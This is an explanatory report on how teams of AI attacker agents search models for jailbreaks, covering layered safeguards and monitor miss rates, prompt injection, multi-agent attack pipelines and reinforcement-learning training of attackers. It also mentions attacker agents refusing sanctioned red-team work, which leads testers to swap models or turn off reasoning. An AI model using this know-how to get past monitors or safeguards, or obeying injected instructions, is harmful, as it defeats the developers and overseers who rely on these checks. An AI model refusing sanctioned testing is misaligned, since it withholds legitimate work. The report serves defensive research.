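# How teams of attacker agents search AI models for jailbreaks and safeguard bypasses

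## What protects a deployed model and what counts as a bypass

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and add further checks around the model in case the training fails. Some users look for ways past these protections. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers look for them too, so that the developer can close the gaps before anyone uses them to do harm. AI models now do much of this searching. An attacker agent is an AI model, usually with tools and memory, instructed or trained to make another model break its rules. The target is the model or product under attack, including any safeguards around it in the test. The judge is the model, program or person that decides whether an attack succeeded.

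An attacker agent rarely has only the model to get past. The safeguard stack is the set of layers that protect a deployed model, from the refusals it learned in training to the rules for closing an account. A bypass is any input or sequence of inputs that gets past one or more of those layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such stack. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and protections at release.) The card covers three models: Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI has since released newer models, but the design is still in use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the smaller GPT-6 models have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and the larger Astra keeps the same misuse monitor and adds other protections.

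### One prohibited request, layer by layer

Suppose a user with an ordinary account asks GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, to find weaknesses in another company's live servers and combine them into a working break-in. OpenAI's policy prohibits this but allows security education, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code. Permitted and prohibited requests therefore use many of the same words, and every layer of protection has to distinguish between them.

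The first protection is the model's own trained refusal. On a set of biology prompts from synthetic data, earlier red teaming and real traffic, OpenAI found that Sol without its outer safeguards responded safely to 94.3% of the severe requests and answered 98.9% of the benign ones. Sol did far worse on prompts that attacker models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, refusing 59.0% of the cyber prompts and only 10.3% of the severe biological ones. These results show how little protection trained refusal alone may give against an attacker who has had time to search, though they do not estimate how the model behaves in ordinary use. On the same test, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and 98.2% of the severe biological ones. In both the card and *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI attributes this improvement to new robustness training. To get past this layer, the user in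 the example must make the model start the break-in and keep working on it over many steps.

If the model does start to answer, activation classifiers may interrupt it. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word, and an activation classifier is a small program trained to recognize patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. When a pattern looks suspicious, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the reply or lets it continue. OpenAI uses this layer on Sol and Terra for higher-risk uses, and trains it anew for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A bypass must get the model to do the harmful work without producing the activation pattern that normally accompanies it. This is probably harder than rewording a request, because the model must still represent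 the task in some form to do it, but only testing can show how much harder.

A two-tier monitor also scans every conversation on all three models. The first tier is a fast topic classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and sends anything that does to the second tier. It does not judge harm, so a student's homework on network security may trigger it without consequence. On Sol and Terra, the first tier combines classifiers that read activations with an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second tier. The user's conversation about breaking into servers would get past the first tier only if none of them classified it as related to cybersecurity.

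The second tier is a slower, more discerning reasoning model that OpenAI trained to place each response within a taxonomy of threats and block those in the high-risk categories. To get past it, harmful content must pass for permitted content even when the model takes its meaning into account. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which describes a similar monitor, notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform reasoning. That is one reason to keep both a classifier and a reasoning model in the stack.

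OpenAI measured the whole monitor's recall, the share of truly high-risk cases that it flags, on a deliberately difficult set that experts had checked. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the monitor missed about one in five cyber cases. Many of the cases were borderline, so the miss rate on flagrant requests may well be lower.

Developers could raise recall by blocking more, but they would also refuse more legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges the friction for benign users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The same trade-off appears in an outside biology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have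 refused and allowed 99% of the benign ones. For Astra, OpenAI reports SecureBio's figures as 82.9% and 95.3%, respectively.

OpenAI also enforces its rules at the account level, across conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to cyber or biological capabilities, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against the person responsible without affecting the company's other users. A user who gets one request past the monitor must therefore also avoid leaving a recognisable pattern over days or weeks of attempts.

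The last layer changes what counts as prohibited. Under its trusted-access programmes, OpenAI verifies security professionals and life-science organisations and allows them narrowly defined work that it blocks for everyone else. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on tasks that require a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) rose from 5% to 90% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for verified defenders. OpenAI still monitors use under these programmes and blocks the highest-risk help, so even a verified defender could not get help with the example's break-in without the server owner's permission. An attacker might instead steal a trusted account. This is not strictly a bypass, because a stolen login is not an input to the model, but OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in the threats that Astra's safeguards must withstand.

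### Why getting past one layer need not cause harm

OpenAI defends the stack by arguing that a damaging cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the model's work would get worse and the attacker's costs would grow exponentially. OpenAI makes a similar argument for biology, but more tentatively. It hypothesises that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans would get in the way even if one answer got past the safeguards.

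If a monitor misses each harmful step with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, then all *n* steps of an attack go unnoticed with probability *m*ⁿ. In OpenAI's evaluation, the monitor missed 19.4% of cyber cases. At that rate, three steps would all escape notice about 0.7% of the time, and ten steps less than once in ten million. But misses are seldom independent, since a disguise that hides one step may well hide the next. In the extreme case, ten steps are as easy to hide as one.

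The strength of the protection therefore depends largely on whether the layers, and the steps, fail together. OpenAI tries to keep the layers from making the same errors, for instance by training biology refusals separately from the classifiers. A reusable disguise is still a danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found jailbreaks that worked across cyber requests in every round of its testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and some were good enough for long agentic tasks. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's outside commentary on the card, accepts the theory that breaking the chain removes most of the offensive danger, because the attacker would still have to do a substantial part of the work. If that is right, the protection depends on whether the classifiers can distinguish one use from another.

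A user can also cause harm without a bypass by splitting a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spreading them over several sessions, accounts and products. For this reason, OpenAI now assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. It has also qualified its earlier view of narrow jailbreaks, which work on only one task. It was comparatively unconcerned about them for GPT-5.6, but for Astra it tracks any that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

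### Jailbreak, universal jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a bypass in which the user gets help that the model should refuse. For example, suppose a library's chat assistant is not allowed to reveal how detective novels end. A reader asks it for a letter from the detective to an aunt, written as if the case has closed, and the assistant's letter names the murderer.

Now suppose the reader finds an opening paragraph that, placed before any question, makes the assistant reveal the ending of every novel in the catalogue and the answers to the library's prize quiz. This is a universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. It is the most dangerous kind by the calculation above, and OpenAI directs most of its automated and third-party testing of GPT-5.6 at it. Even a universal jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it confuses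 the model so much that its answers lose their value, as some jailbreaks do. OpenAI therefore tests a candidate on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether it works across tasks and whether the model still performs well under it.

A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override those of a higher authority. Suppose a librarian asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page of book reviews, and the page contains a hidden line telling AI systems to recommend a particular novel. If the summary recommends that novel, the injection has worked. This injection is indirect because it arrives in third-party content. A direct injection comes from a user who tries to override the developer's instructions.

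The hidden line did not make the assistant reveal an ending, so it broke no safety rule. In a survey of attacks on AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy and causes something prohibited. If the hidden line had made the assistant print the murderer's name, it would have been both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

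Under these definitions, whether an answer is a jailbreak depends on what the developer has chosen to prohibit, which can change. thezvi points out that nobody needs to fool a model into answering defensive security requests if it never refuses them. Agents also complicate the definitions because they can do harm before they write a final reply. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on two small open models and found that a defence could make the final response safe while leaving planning, memory or tool use unsafe. Large commercial models may behave differently, but a test that checks only the final response would miss any such failures in them.

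### What the attacker can see

Results also depend on how much of the target the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and sees only the outputs, as any customer does, though it may practise on other models. With white-box access, it has the model's full weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model less likely to refuse. Grey-box access is between the two and reveals some internal signals. Mia and colleagues also use "white-box" for attackers who have information about the defences, which OpenAI would call grey-box.

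For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave outside testers a special connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels in real time. The UK institute also received the exact wording of the policies. Testers with this access can see which layer stopped an attempt and work on that layer, whereas a customer would see only that the attempt had failed. Grey-box tests like these therefore overstate how quickly an outsider would find a given bypass. The access matters less to how well the bypass works afterwards, because the next person may be able to use the same prompt without it.

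### From human testers to teams of agents

Red teaming means attacking a system, on its owner's behalf or in the public interest, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The name comes from military exercises in which a red side plays the enemy. For language models, it began with people writing hostile prompts by hand, and human experts still do a good deal of it. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another, while a classifier picked out the offensive replies. PAIR, in 2023, let an attacker model read the target's reply, revise its prompt and try again. TAP, in 2024, had the attacker write several variants at each stage, discard the unpromising ones and branch out from the rest. Both needed only black-box access. Mia and colleagues list the usual limits of such methods, including heavy use of queries and poor transfer to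 strongly aligned models. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on. Later systems have overtaken these methods. For GPT-5.6 alone, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, which found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI to repair.

PAIR and TAP each use one attacker model and another model that scores its attempts. A search is multi-agent when several attackers or specialised roles take part and each one's work affects what the others do. One agent might study the target's refusals and propose a line of attack that a second agent turns into prompts, or an attacker might drop an approach because another agent's notes show that it has already failed. A hundred copies of the same attacker do not meet this definition if no copy learns what another has tried. Such a group may still find a great deal because it makes a hundred times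 as many attempts, so it is the proper comparison for any claim that coordination helps.

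## How a team of attacker agents divides and shares the work

### One cycle of a campaign

A campaign is a series of attempts on one target, usually made by working through a list of prohibited requests. Automated campaigns tend to repeat the same short cycle, whether one agent does all the work or several share it. The developer of the library assistant described earlier, which must not reveal how detective novels end, might set a team of agents to find out whether it will.

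The planner chooses an approach based on the goal, which is to get the name of the murderer in a certain novel, and the team's notes on earlier attempts. If the assistant has refused direct questions but will write letters in character, the planner may decide to ask for a letter from the detective to an aunt. It sends a short plan to the attacker, which decides the wording.

The attacker receives the plan and the conversation so far, then writes the next message to the target. The target sees only the conversation. It replies with a cheerful letter that mentions an arrest without naming the person arrested.

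A judge then compares the reply with the original goal and returns a score, usually with a reason. Here the reason would be that the letter complies with the request but names nobody. The critic, or optimiser, receives the message, the reply, the score and the reason, and proposes a change. It might suggest making the aunt a friend of the culprit's family, so that the letter has to say whom the police arrested. After several low scores, the planner may do better to give up on letters altogether. X-Teaming, a multi-agent method from 2025, has separate steps for improving a message and revising the plan.

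Finally, the result goes into shared memory, a record of attempts and results that several agents can read and add to. An entry might hold the goal, the approach, the message, the score and the judge's reason. If the team records only its successes, the next planner cannot see which approaches have already failed and may repeat them.

One model can play several of these roles. *PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) uses one attacker model both to plan and to write messages, with different instructions at each stage, and a separate model to score the replies. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 190 automated methods, still classes PLAGUE as multi-agent. Most of the methods in that review use a single attack agent, not counting the target and the judge.

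### Four ways to arrange the roles

The arrangements differ mainly in who learns from a result, and this largely determines how each one fails.

| Arrangement | Who learns from a result | Where it tends to break down |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parallel attackers | Only the attacker that obtained it | Attackers repeat one another's failures |
| Fixed pipeline of roles | The next role in the line | An early mistake or a bad judge misdirects every later role |
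| Orchestrator with subordinates | The orchestrator, which decides what to pass on | The orchestrator loses track of a long campaign or refuses the work |
| Peers with shared memory | Any agent that reads the record | Agents crowd around early successes, including false ones |

Feffer and colleagues used the first arrangement in their simulations. Their attacker model wrote 100 prompts for each of 45 sets of instructions, and PAIR, the revise-and-retry method from 2023, then refined them. The attempts shared no findings. This suited the experiment, which had to vary only the instructions. In a search for bypasses it would waste effort, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and each would have to learn separately that an idea fails. However, a mistaken score misdirects only the attacker that receives it.

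PLAGUE is a fixed pipeline with three phases. First, the planner retrieves past successes on similar goals and writes a plan of several steps. The primer then works through all but the last step, gradually moving the conversation towards the subject. Finally, the finisher stops following the plan and continues that conversation, trying for the original goal until it succeeds or reaches its limit on calls to the target.

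Every later phase depends on the scorer, so Bhuiya and colleagues gave it a detailed marking scheme. The scorer marks each reply out of ten, with up to four points for relevance to the goal and up to two each for compliance, practicality and detail. A completely off-topic reply gets no points for practicality or detail, however detailed it is. During the primer phase, the scorer marks replies against the current step instead of the final goal, because earlier methods tended to drift over long conversations.

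PLAGUE also protects against lost context in two ways. When the target refuses a step, the system deletes that exchange from the target's copy of the conversation but keeps it in the attacker's, so the attacker can still learn from the refusal. To keep the attacker's own history from overflowing, the system replaces older replies with a summary, which may leave out the detail that explained a refusal.

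Bhuiya and colleagues tested PLAGUE on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks, and graded the best reply to each with StrongREJECT, a published marking scheme. PLAGUE succeeded on 81.4% of the requests against OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% against Claude Opus 4.1, both since replaced by newer models. The best choice of components depended on the target. Against Opus 4.1, PLAGUE did worse than existing methods when it used one published attack method as its finisher, but about 40% better than the best of them when it used another. Because a fixed pipeline does not change its own parts during a campaign, someone has to find the right combination for each target.

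### An orchestrator that controls what the target sees

An orchestrator can make some of these choices as it goes along. In *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026), a single auditor agent calls several published attack methods as services. The services propose plans and messages and score the replies. The auditor decides whether to keep an exchange, go back to an earlier point, abandon a line of attack or change the tools that the target can use.

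Dou and Yang argue that many long attacks fail because unsuccessful attempts stay in the conversation and make the target more likely to refuse later requests. They ran X-Teaming with and without AJAR on 200 HarmBench requests, targeting Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. X-Teaming succeeded on 65% of the requests without AJAR and 76% with it. Adding AJAR made the attack succeed on 47 requests where it had failed, but fail on 25 where it had succeeded. Dou and Yang report that chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. A simple test on those paired counts gives a probability closer to one in a hundred, which is still reasonable evidence of an improvement.

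In 36 of the 47 rescued cases, the auditor had gone back to an earlier point at least once before it succeeded. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because difficult requests produce more refusals, and so more occasions to go back, whether or not going back helps. AJAR's advantage on Crescendo, a method of gradual escalation, is much less certain. AJAR succeeded on 91% of requests and Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit on 87.5%, a difference of only seven requests.

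In the same study, Dou and Yang gave the target model access to tools, and Crescendo's success rate fell from 91% to 78% and X-Teaming's from 76% to 55.5%. The success rate of ActorAttack, which plans more in advance, rose from 51% to 56%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls and their results fill up the conversation and interrupt a gradual build-up, while an attack that establishes its scenario early may benefit from the added realism. The target was weak by current standards, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the rates. A team that did well against a chat assistant may need to be organized differently against an agent.

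### Five small models with a shared memory

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), from the Oslo research centre SimulaMet, is the clearest published example of peers with shared memory. The researchers ran five copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a consumer laptop. Each copy had its own strategy: overriding the target's instructions directly, role-playing, escalating over several turns, disguising the wording, or altering attacks that had already worked. All five drew on a shared memory of successful attacks.

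The swarm worked in rounds, which Riegler and colleagues call generations, a term from evolutionary computing. This is a way of searching for good solutions by imitating natural selection, and it has three basic operations:

- Selection keeps the attempts that scored best and discards the rest. The swarm kept two from each generation.
- Crossover makes a new attempt from parts of two old ones. In the library example, if one message succeeded by asking for a letter and another by asking about events after the trial, their offspring might ask for a letter about events after the trial.
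- Mutation changes part of an attempt more or less at random, for example by turning the aunt into a former colleague. Most changes do no good, but a few open up something that nobody had planned.

Crossover and mutation create new attacks, since selection alone would only repeat those the swarm already had. The judge's scores determine which of the new attacks the swarm keeps.

Riegler and colleagues ran the attacks in January 2026 against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models had superseded both by the middle of the year. Five agents tried to get each target to provide instructions for making explosives, a template for a phishing email, and help with breaking into a computer system. Each agent attempted each task once in each of 15 generations, which gives 225 attacks per target.

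Against GPT-4o, the judge counted 10 of 30 attacks (33.3%) as successful in the first two generations and 79 of 120 (65.8%) in generations 7 to 14, counting from zero. The whole run had 137 judged successes, so the five generations in between must have had 48 in 75 attacks (64%). Nearly all of the improvement had therefore come by that middle period. The last generation reached 73.3%, but these samples are small, and that is 11 attacks out of 15.

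The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4, as scored by the judge, also rose from 6.7% to 46.7%, but the author who read those responses found no usable harmful content in any of them. Such mistakes are particularly damaging in a swarm because when a judge counts a refusal as a success, the memory stores the prompt that produced it and other agents build on that prompt. The swarm may then get steadily better at eliciting refusals that the judge mistakes for compliance.

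Riegler and colleagues report one run per target and no comparison group without shared memory, so the curve does not show that sharing caused the rise. It does show that a search for jailbreaks does not need a large model. When the same small model had to find nine flaws planted in a program without hand-made aids, it could not trigger any of them. Riegler and colleagues' explanation is that variety and persistence help in a search for jailbreaks, and a group can supply both, while finding the flaws took several steps of reasoning across different files, which the model could not manage.

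### Remembering failures and explaining them

The swarm's memory held only successes, but *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker agent, DTap-Red, whose memory also covers common failures. DTap-Red attacks AI agents that use tools, inside simulated versions of more than 50 services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Its memory has three layers, organised by category of risk, harmful goal and what the attacker can reach. When it faces a new goal, DTap-Red can therefore look up earlier attempts that had similar goals or were made with similar access.

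Memory can also narrow a search too early, because an agent that always copies the best entry never tries anything else. DTap-Red deals with this by exploring widely at first and relying more on its stored experience later. PLAGUE more simply picks a strategy at random if it finds too few relevant ones in its library.

DTap-Red uses one judge to decide whether an attack worked and another to explain why it did not. The first checks the state of the simulated services, for example whether an unauthorised payment has gone through, so an agent that only says it has made the payment does not count as a success. After a failure, the second judge reads the record of what the target did and looks for the cause, which a score of zero would not show. For example, the attacker should place the hidden instruction somewhere else if the target never opened the email that contained it, but should change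 the instruction if the target read and rejected it.

When Chen and colleagues stated the harmful goals directly to the agents, nearly all of them refused. The team then used DTap-Red to develop attacks on an agent running GPT-5.1, with at most ten rounds for each, and tried those attacks on eight other combinations of agent software and model. Success rates ranged from 17.7% to 55.7% when the attacker worked through third-party content, and from 26.9% to 59.6% when the attacker was the user. People had picked these attacks from those that had already worked on the first agent, so new attacks that hadn't been selected this way would probably succeed less often.

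### What people still do

Chen and colleagues call DTap-Red fully autonomous, and it does run its attacks unaided once it has a goal and a judge. Human experts collected the policies, extracted the categories of risk, designed the goals and the judges that check them, and reviewed the finished attacks. Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours on the whole project over 20 months, and model use cost about $120,000. The project also produced the simulated services and a large set of harmless tasks, so these totals don't show what a single campaign requires, but they give an idea of how much human preparation an autonomous attacker may depend on.

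People can supply ideas as well as goals. In Composition of Principles, which Chen Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, people write general principles for changing a request and an agent decides which to combine. Leaving the choice to an agent helps because ten principles make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, more than most testers would want to work through by hand. Feffer and colleagues class this as a single-agent method, but the work is still divided between the agent and people, who finish their part before the search begins.

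It is less clear how much such human ideas contribute. Bhuiya and colleagues found that in AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system that builds its own library of strategies, only the strategies people supplied at the start seemed to improve results noticeably, though they did not test this in a controlled way. Their own library also began with two strategies adapted from an existing attack.

In other semi-automated teams, people give direction throughout. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present a product of their security company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. An operator describes the goal in ordinary language. An agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes the program that runs them, carries out the attacks and sorts the results by severity. The operator can then ask for a different method, or for more work where an attack partly succeeded. In a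 demonstration against Meta's Llama Scout, the agent followed one operator's instructions and ran 674 attacks across 68 goals in about three hours, with no code written by hand.

The demonstration also shows why someone has to check the results. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, which matches the 573 findings of any severity, but they count only 401 of the 674 attacks, or 59.5%, as full jailbreaks. They acknowledge that automated judges can overstate severity or mistake partial compliance for a jailbreak, and their system lets the operator reclassify a finding and then recalculates the totals. One afternoon of attacks produced 232 findings marked critical, and checking which of them are real could take longer than running the attacks.

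Dheekonda and colleagues say that their agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but they did not compare it with expert testers. They cite an earlier analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, so the gap probably exaggerates what automation adds. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says that skilled people are still better at long and subtle reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, new chains of exploits, and kinds of target with little history of attacks. This is one developer's judgement, but Dheekonda has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

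### When the attacker refuses

An attacker agent may refuse to help with a legitimate test because its underlying model has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the orchestrating agent sometimes refuses to assemble an attack because the underlying model classes the operator's objective as harmful. The most strongly aligned models refuse in sensitive areas such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Llama Scout demonstration therefore used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge. Feffer and colleagues' attacker also refused when they let it reason before answering, so they turned its reasoning off.

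Both solutions can weaken the attacker, since a more willing model may be less capable and a model without its reasoning may plan less well. Refusals can also distort the results. If the log records only successes against the target, a category in which the attacker refused to try looks the same as one in which the target resisted every attack. Teams testing these areas therefore need to count the attacker's refusals separately.

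### Instructions for people and for agents

Instructions for attacker agents often try to keep the agents from refusing. Feffer and colleagues compared the instructions given to human testers in 38 exercises with those used in 190 automated methods. They found that instructions for people often set limits, such as allowing testers to document a destructive action but not carry it out, while instructions for agents commonly say that no legal or ethical constraint applies. They think removing the limits may be necessary to get past the agents' own safety training.

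Agents use the score from each attempt to choose the next one, whereas people usually make their attempts first and find out which ones counted when they or someone else reviews them. A vague standard of success may therefore send an entire automated search in the wrong direction. It is less harmful in a human exercise, where a reviewer can apply common sense at the end.

People also tend to do several jobs, such as trying a prompt and then judging the reply, while automated systems generally give each agent a single role. Organisers recruit people for their expertise, such as a medical background, and give them instructions specific to a field, but they tell an agent to act as an expert, usually without saying what the expert would know.

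Feffer and colleagues based this comparison on documents and did not test people against agents. In their experiment, they gave an agent instructions adapted from ones written for people in five real exercises, and varied the type of harm and how precisely the instructions named it. The agent targeted five open models. Across 20,812 usable results, the judge counted 21.7% as successful when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was lower with definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%). Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones.

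The figures for examples and definitions are less certain than the number of attacks suggests, because only two of the five original texts contained examples and only two contained definitions. Some other feature of those texts could explain the differences. The effect of the type of harm named in the instructions is more certain, because Feffer and colleagues assigned the harm types themselves. Changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The person who writes the brief for a team of agents can therefore affect the result nearly as much as the choice of target model does.

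## How attacker agents are trained and redesigned

Keeping notes can help a team avoid repeating its mistakes, but it doesn't change the agents themselves. Between campaigns, researchers can improve the attackers by training an attacker's model on the results of its attempts, having another model redesign the whole team, or having agents write better attack algorithms.

### What the training rewards

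Developers usually train attackers with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. To train an attacker against the library assistant, the developer gives it a requested harm *g*, such as revealing the murderer in a certain novel. The attacker writes a prompt *x*, the assistant replies with *y*, and the judge scores the reply. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's objective as the average of that score over many attempts. Training adjusts the attacker's weights to raise this average and leaves the target and the judge unchanged.

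An attacker that pursues only the average score can go wrong in two ways. It may use one trick, such as the letter to the aunt, for every novel, so that after a thousand successes the developer knows of only one weakness. It may also drift to an easier request, such as the ending of a story that the assistant has just made up, which a careless judge might accept. Researchers therefore add rewards for variety and for staying on the requested harm. In general form, the objective is then

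*J* = E[ *S*(*g*, *y*) + *a* · *D*(*x*) + *b* · *F*(*g*, *y*) ]

Here E is the average over requests, prompts and replies, and *S* is the judge's score. *D* measures how much a prompt differs from the attacker's other prompts, and *F* measures how closely the reply matches the original request. The weights *a* and *b* set how much success the developer will give up for more varied prompts and closer replies, respectively.

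Real systems implement these terms differently. *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds two diversity rewards, one for the strategy of an attack and one for the way the conversation carries it out. *SEMA* (2026) includes faithfulness in the score, which combines how well the final answer matches the original intent, how risky the answer is, and how detailed it is. Burzyński and colleagues use neither term but penalise the attacker for moving too far from its starting model. On the task they used to study this penalty, two of three attackers trained without it ended up writing nearly the same prompt every time. When the penalty was too strong, two of three runs failed.

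Whatever terms the reward includes, the attacker learns to get high scores from the judge, even where the judge is wrong. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) reduces this risk by training an attacker to persuade an agent to use its tools in a prohibited way, because whether the agent did so can be verified.

### What variety costs

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured how far these aims conflict. Their attacker, an open model with 27 billion parameters, received a description of one of 14 categories of harm, such as defamation, and wrote thousands of prompts meant to produce any reply in that category. They trained it on pairs of prompts, one that worked and one that failed. They removed near-duplicates from the successful examples to increase variety. To increase what they call fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts worked but one read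 more like a real user's message.

Fidelity here means realism, not staying on a requested harm. Staying on a requested harm matters less in Jailbreak-Zero, because any reply that breaks the category's policy counts. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate is the share of prompts for which the judge found all five sampled replies unsafe.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct topics per category | Likeness to real users' prompts |
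|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and variety | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and realism | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all of these | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone left the attacker less varied and less realistic than before. Adding variety as a training goal nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. The attacker also got above a 10% success rate in 12 of the 14 categories instead of 13. A developer looking for weaknesses to repair would probably accept these losses, while one estimating how often real users will get harmful replies has more reason to trade some success for realism.

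Hu and colleagues also trained the attacker on nine categories and tested it on the other five. Its success rate rose two- to fourfold in both groups, but with more than 3,000 examples per category, it began to fall in the five new categories because the attacker had specialised. In another test, they twice trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far and retrained the attacker each time. The attacker's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%.

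The method's headline success rates on HarmBench requests are much higher, at 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since replaced. In that test, a request counted as a success if any of 30 preselected prompts produced a harmful reply, which is far easier than getting five harmful replies out of five from a single prompt.

### Why an attacker may learn nothing

An untrained attacker succeeded against Llama 3.1 about a fifth of the time, so it had many successes to learn from. But a well-protected model may refuse every attempt. Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation, in which the attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request and the method compares each prompt's score with the group's average. If every prompt fails or every prompt succeeds, the scores are all equal and the attacker has nothing to learn from.

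Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, put this as a probability. If each prompt succeeds with probability *s*, a group of *K* prompts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

With groups of 16 attempts, an attacker that succeeds one time in ten can learn from about 81% of its groups. One that succeeds one time in a thousand can learn from only 1.6%, so it needs roughly fifty times as many attempts to make the same progress, and more attempts do not help an attacker that never succeeds.

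Yin and colleagues found this with prompt injection. They tried to train a small attacker model with four billion parameters directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of the best existing training methods each ended with a success rate of zero.

### Practice on weaker targets

One remedy is to reward partial progress. The research organisation Transluce did this with what it calls investigator agents, attackers trained by reinforcement learning to get a target model to produce a specified behaviour. In September 2025 it reported on investigators that sought detailed instructions for 48 prohibited tasks involving explosives, illegal drugs, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

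The method Burzyński and colleagues describe samples replies from a modified copy of the target that complies more readily, then calculates how likely the original target would have been to give the same replies. If one prompt gives a harmful reply a one-in-a-billion chance and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, neither would succeed in a test of any practical size, but the second earns a higher reward, so the attacker can tell which prompt is closer to working. The calculation needs the target's internal probabilities. Transluce also studied training with black-box access and ways to combine rewards from several targets.

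Burzyński and colleagues instead train the attacker on weakened copies of the target. They first fine-tune a copy so that it rarely refuses, then reduce the effect of the fine-tuning in steps until the copy matches the original. The attacker moves to the next copy when its average score is high enough. If the steps are too large, the attacker hasn't learned enough by the time it reaches the original, and it fails.

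They compared this curriculum with Transluce's reward and with direct training, using Transluce's tasks and a nine-billion-parameter attacker. The targets were two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In one experiment, they trained a separate attacker for each task, choosing tasks on which thousands of attempts by the untrained attacker had all failed. The curriculum did best in all 12 combinations of task and target. Its success rate ranged from 26% to 61% against gpt-oss-120b and from under 1% to 50% against Gemma. Transluce's reward and direct training each had a success rate above 1% in only one of the 12 combinations.

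The result changed when a single attacker trained on eight tasks together and then faced 39 new ones. Transluce's reward did best, with success on 60.0% of attempts against Gemma and 62.8% against gpt-oss-120b. The curriculum reached 44.2% and 54.3%, and direct training reached 7.0% and 56.4%. A likely reason is that the easier tasks in a mixed set prepare the attacker for the harder ones, much as a curriculum would. If so, a developer may gain more from training on a wider range of requests than from improving the reward.

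Another reason is that attackers trained on a single task with Transluce's reward often kept refusing to write any attack. In a follow-up on one explosives task, Burzyński and colleagues removed those refusals in advance, but only one of three runs succeeded, so refusal cannot explain all the failures. Their own figures depend on an automated judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the targets. Other judges tended to score gpt-oss-120b's replies lower, so the rates against it are probably somewhat too high.

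None of this was expensive. A run on a single task cost about $50 and a run on several tasks about $200.

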